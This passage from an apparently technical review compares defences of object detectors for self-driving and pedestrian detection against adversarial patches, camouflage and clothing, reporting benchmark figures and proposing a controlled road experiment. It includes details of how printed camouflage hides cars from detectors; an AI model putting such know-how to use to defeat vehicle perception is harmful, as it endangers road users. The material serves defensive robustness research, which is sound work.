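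For a person whose box measures 60 × 180 pixels, the square's side is 0.28 times the box's diagonal, or 54 pixels. The 32 smaller squares that remain cover about 13 per cent of the box, and colours inside them may change by up to 64 levels out of 255. The program also adds noise of up to four levels to the whole image.

The random placement stops the detector from using the patch as a clue to the edges of the box. The camouflaged Audi posed a similar risk, because its pattern appeared only on the car. The program uses each backward pass to update both the detector and the perturbations, so training takes about as long as usual.

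Li and colleagues tested the detectors on two kinds of adversarial clothing, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. They rendered a 3D figure wearing the clothes and inserted it into 130 background photographs. They also tested AdvPatch, a square patch for hiding people from detectors. The attacker had full access to each detector. The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP, in per cent, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise only | PBCAT |
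|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered people, no attack | 86.4 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Rendered people, AdvTexture | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| Rendered people, AdvCaT | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| Photographs, no attack | 96.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| Photographs, AdvPatch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |

The clothing attacks were adaptive and of a kind not included in the training. None of the camera-only 3D studies described earlier reports such a demanding test of its hardened detector. However, the hardened detector still lost about a third of its AP to either kind of clothing.

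Neither the patches nor the noise would have achieved this alone. With patches only, AP was 1.6 against AdvTexture and 0.8 against AdvCaT, hardly better than with ordinary training. Adding the noise raised the scores to 24.9 and 19.5, and choosing the squares by their gradients raised them to 63.3 and 56.4. (The first of these figures differs slightly from the 60.2 in the main comparison.)

Training with larger patches did not help against clothing that covers most of the body. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's side length cut AP against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues suggest that a large patch destroys too much information about the object for the detector to learn. If so, constantly changing camouflage over a whole car could also be hard to train on, even though fine-tuning on one fixed pattern worked well for some BEV detectors.

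The benefit also varied between detectors. With PBCAT, FCOS reached 55.1 against AdvTexture and 26.0 against AdvCaT, while DN-DETR reached 16.8 and 56.8 respectively. The kind of clothing a defence works well against can evidently depend on the detector.

Li and colleagues then ran Faster R-CNN on four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes, indoors and outdoors. They report that the ordinary version often missed these people and the PBCAT version found them in most frames, but they give no detection rates. The designers of the two attacks supplied the videos, so the clothes were probably not optimised against the PBCAT detector. That would make this physical test milder than the adaptive attacks, which were run only in simulation.

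### Training classifiers on rectangles

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, asked whether training on pixel noise protects a classifier against attacks that use physical objects. They simulated patterned glasses that mislead face recognition and stickers that make a stop sign look like another sign. The glasses covered 6.5 per cent of the image.

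The best noise-trained face classifier recognised fewer than 70 per cent of ordinary faces, about 20 points below the original classifier, and fewer than 40 per cent under strong attacks with the glasses. On stop signs with stickers, the best noise-trained classifier's accuracy stayed below 50 per cent under the stronger attacks. These classifiers withstood the noise used in their training much better, so the training had worked, but its protection did not carry over to the glasses or stickers. SABER did not include this check on whether the training had worked.

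Wu and colleagues then trained classifiers on images containing a fixed-size adversarial rectangle, which the attacker can position and colour freely. They report that these classifiers were highly robust against the glasses, the stickers and adversarial patches, even though glasses and stickers are not single rectangles.

The version of PBCAT trained only on patches failed against clothing, which covers most of a person, whereas glasses and stickers cover only a small part of the image. Training on small patches may therefore protect a 3D detector better against a sticker on a car door than against camouflage that covers the whole car.

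Wu and colleagues tested only digital attacks. They deliberately left out changes of viewpoint and the limits of printing, and used "physically realizable" to mean that somebody could build the object. Their results therefore support training on local patterns instead of faint noise, but are not direct evidence of how well it works on photographs of real glasses or stickers.

### Does success in simulation carry over to the road?

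Cheng et al. and Li et al. both argue that a defence that works in simulation should work even better in reality, because printing errors, changing light and camera noise usually weaken an adversarial pattern.

Printed patterns appear to do less harm than simulated ones. Liu and colleagues found that, in simulation, a random pattern on a car succeeded 28 per cent of the time against an undefended Faster R-CNN. In their physical test, the detector found a printed model car in 81.8 per cent of frames with the random pattern, the same as with the original paint. SABER's cylinder was also less effective when printed.

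However, these comparisons come from undefended detectors, and a hardened one may respond differently. Suppose an ordinary detector misses 80 per cent of cars when the camouflage is rendered and 50 per cent when it is printed. Training might reduce the rendered figure to 10 per cent by teaching the detector the exact colours of the pattern. Printed colours are duller, so the detector might still miss 30 per cent of the real cars. The defence would then have cut the miss rate by 70 percentage points in simulation but only 20 on the road.

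A detector could also learn to rely on flaws in the rendering, such as missing shadows or unnaturally sharp edges. Real objects lack these flaws, so any protection that depends on them would disappear outside the renderings. LiDAR training has the same problem. In Tu and colleagues' first roof-load experiment, a detector could learn to recognise an added load by the points that remain behind it, which a real load would have blocked.

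The 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues gives some reason to think that the protection does not come mainly from such flaws. In one version of the training, they applied the patterns directly to street photographs without pasting in a car. The network trained this way could not have learned the edges of a pasted car, yet the attack on a tenth of the pixels shifted its estimates by only 0.82 m, compared with 6.08 m for the original network. Pasting in the SUV during training reduced the shift to 0.25 m. That extra gain could come from practice with a car at different distances and angles, or partly from familiarity with pasted pictures.

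They also removed training pictures in which the SUV wrongly covered other objects, and the error remained at 0.25 m. Pasting the SUV as if the two cameras were only 27 cm apart did more harm, and the hardened network blurred the car's outline. Correct distances may therefore matter more than a perfectly realistic scene, at least for a network that learns from two views.

PBCAT also adds its patterns directly to photographs, so its detectors cannot have learned the flaws of a 3D renderer during hardening. The drawback for a 3D detector is that a real pattern wraps around an object and looks different from each camera, while separate changes to six camera images need not correspond to any single object. Where two views overlap, the changes could even contradict each other.

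A good result for a 2D detector may also overstate the benefit for a 3D one. The hardened Faster R-CNN only has to draw a box around the person in the image, while a 3D detector could find the person and still place the box several metres from their true position. Monodepth2's results suggest that hardening can also protect distance estimates, but the only test with a printed attack used a patch on the back of a car.

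### How much better rendering helps

More realistic training pictures should reduce these problems. Liu and colleagues measured how much rendering affects attacks, but not defences. A physically based renderer produces realistic pictures by simulating how light reflects from surfaces, but it provides no usable gradients for changing a pattern. A differentiable renderer provides gradients but simulates simpler lighting.

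Liu and colleagues combined the CARLA simulator with a differentiable renderer. CARLA draws the street and the unpatterned parts of the car, the renderer draws the patterned parts, and a mask joins the two images. Random changes in brightness and contrast make the pattern less sensitive to lighting.

They printed two camouflages, one made with the combined pictures and one with the differentiable renderer alone, and filmed each on a 1:20 model car. Both were optimised against Faster R-CNN. The table shows the percentage of frames in which undefended 2D detectors found the car.

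| Detector | Original paint | Random pattern | Differentiable renderer only | Combined renderers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8 | 81.8 | 50.0 | 9.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5 | 44.3 | 78.4 | 1.1 |
| SSD | 84.1 | 95.5 | 77.3 | 70.5 |
| DETR | 80.7 | 69.3 | 39.8 | 20.5 |
| DINO | 58.0 | 45.5 | 31.8 | 12.5 |
| DDQ | 78.4 | 70.5 | 28.4 | 14.8 |

On average, the six detectors detected the car in 74 per cent of frames with the original paint, 51 per cent with the simpler camouflage and 21 per cent with the combined one. Better rendering more than doubled the drop in detection caused by the printed pattern. The sample is small, as the percentages are consistent with 88 frames per test, all showing the same model car on a turntable.

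The improvement varied greatly. The combined camouflage had a success rate of 87.2 per cent against SSD in simulation, but SSD still detected the printed version in 70.5 per cent of frames. Realistic surroundings did not close the gap between simulated and printed results for this detector.

These results weaken the claim that simulation is always the harder test. An attacker with a better renderer can print a more effective pattern than the one the defender simulated. YOLOv3 found the car more often with the simpler camouflage than with the original paint, but the combined camouflage hid the car in almost every frame. A defender who printed only the simpler pattern might conclude that YOLOv3 needed no protection.

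Training on the combined pictures could prepare a detector better for real objects, but nobody appears to have tested this. Liu and colleagues report results for an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN only in simulation. A possible flaw in their method is that a detector could learn to recognise the join between the two pictures, which runs along the edge of the camouflage because the simpler renderer still draws that part.

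### Letting the camera look again

The system in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) moves the camera to view a suspicious scene from other positions. This changes which images the network receives, whereas adversarial training changes how the network interprets them.

At each step, one network combines the new image with a stored summary of the earlier ones and makes a prediction. A second network uses the updated summary to choose the next camera movement. It learns by trial and error, with rewards for movements that reduce prediction errors and uncertainty. For training, Yang and colleagues prepare a varied collection of adversarial patches in advance so that they don't have to search for new ones at every step.

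They report a 95 per cent reduction in attack success across several tasks, including object detection for driving, and say the protection extends to unseen and adaptive attacks. The approach makes sense for patterns that work only from certain angles, such as the camouflage on the simulated Audi, which nearly eliminated detection in some positions and had little effect in others.

A self-driving car gets new views of an obstacle as it moves, but unlike a robot that can walk around an object, it cannot leave its lane to inspect a parked car, and it may have to brake before it gets a better view. Attackers can also optimise a pattern over many viewpoints. But a car that misses an obstacle in one frame and detects it in the next may have time to react, so physical tests should measure detection over the whole approach to an obstacle, not just in separate frames.

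### The missing experiment

A direct test would run three versions of the same 3D detector on the same recordings. The researchers would adapt the detector to their vehicle's cameras with ordinary images before hardening it, because adapting it afterwards could undo some of the protection.

They would then make three copies and train each for the same number of updates:

- The standard copy continues on ordinary driving images.
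- The clean-augmented copy also trains on rendered cars in normal paint.
- The hardened copy trains on the same rendered cars in the same poses, but with adversarial patterns.

Every rendered car needs a correct bounding box. Without the copy of the detector trained on added cars that had no adversarial patterns, the researchers could not tell whether an improvement came from the patterns or from having more pictures of cars. This problem affected both Adv3D and the fine-tuning on the camouflaged Audi.

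The physical objects would include a car in plain paint, one with a random pattern, one with a printed copy of a training pattern and one with a new pattern from the same method. After training, the researchers would also need to optimise an adaptive pattern against each of the three detectors, using the same amount of computation for each. If they made one only for the hardened copy, they would be testing the other two on a pattern optimised against a different detector, and the comparison would be unfair to the defence.

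The test vehicle would approach each object repeatedly and store the raw sensor data. All three detectors would process the same recordings, so weather and light could not cause differences between them. Changes in weather and light could still affect the comparison between patterns, so the researchers should alternate the patterns during the day. This would be easier with several identical cars, or with panels that attach to one car, than with a full vinyl wrap that has to be changed each time.

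Finally, they would render each pattern onto a car at the positions in the recordings. These comparisons would separate most of the explanations that the existing studies leave open:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Standard and clean-augmented detectors, same recordings | The benefit of extra rendered cars |
| Clean-augmented and hardened detectors, same recordings | The benefit of adversarial patterns in training |
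| Hardened detector, training pattern and new pattern | Dependence on the exact training pattern |
| Hardened detector, new pattern and adaptive pattern | The attacker's gain from access to the defended detector |
| Hardened detector, rendered and printed copies | The effect of printing, real light and rendering flaws |

For each approach, the researchers should record the distance at which the model first detects the car reliably and the position error of its boxes. They should report missed cars and misplaced boxes separately. Recordings of an empty road, and of the same patterns on a wall or a large board, would show whether the hardened model has started detecting cars that are not there.

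Each approach, rather than each frame, should count as one independent trial, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Suppose the clean-augmented detector fails to find the car in time in 40 per cent of approaches and the hardened one in 20 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, about 80 approaches per pattern would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Fewer would be enough if the hardened detector failed mostly in approaches where the other detector failed too. Testing seven patterns, including the plain paint and three adaptive ones, would take 560 approaches. At two minutes each, recording them would take about 19 hours, plus the time for changing patterns.

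A LiDAR version would use roof loads instead of paint. The clean-augmented detector would train with ordinary furniture, canoes and bicycles on the roof, and the hardened one with optimised shapes. Printed colours would matter much less, but the material would still matter. Tu and colleagues' simulation assumes that every laser pulse that hits the load returns a point, while a dark or shiny material may return fewer. The researchers should therefore build each shape in both a matt, light material and a dark or shiny one.
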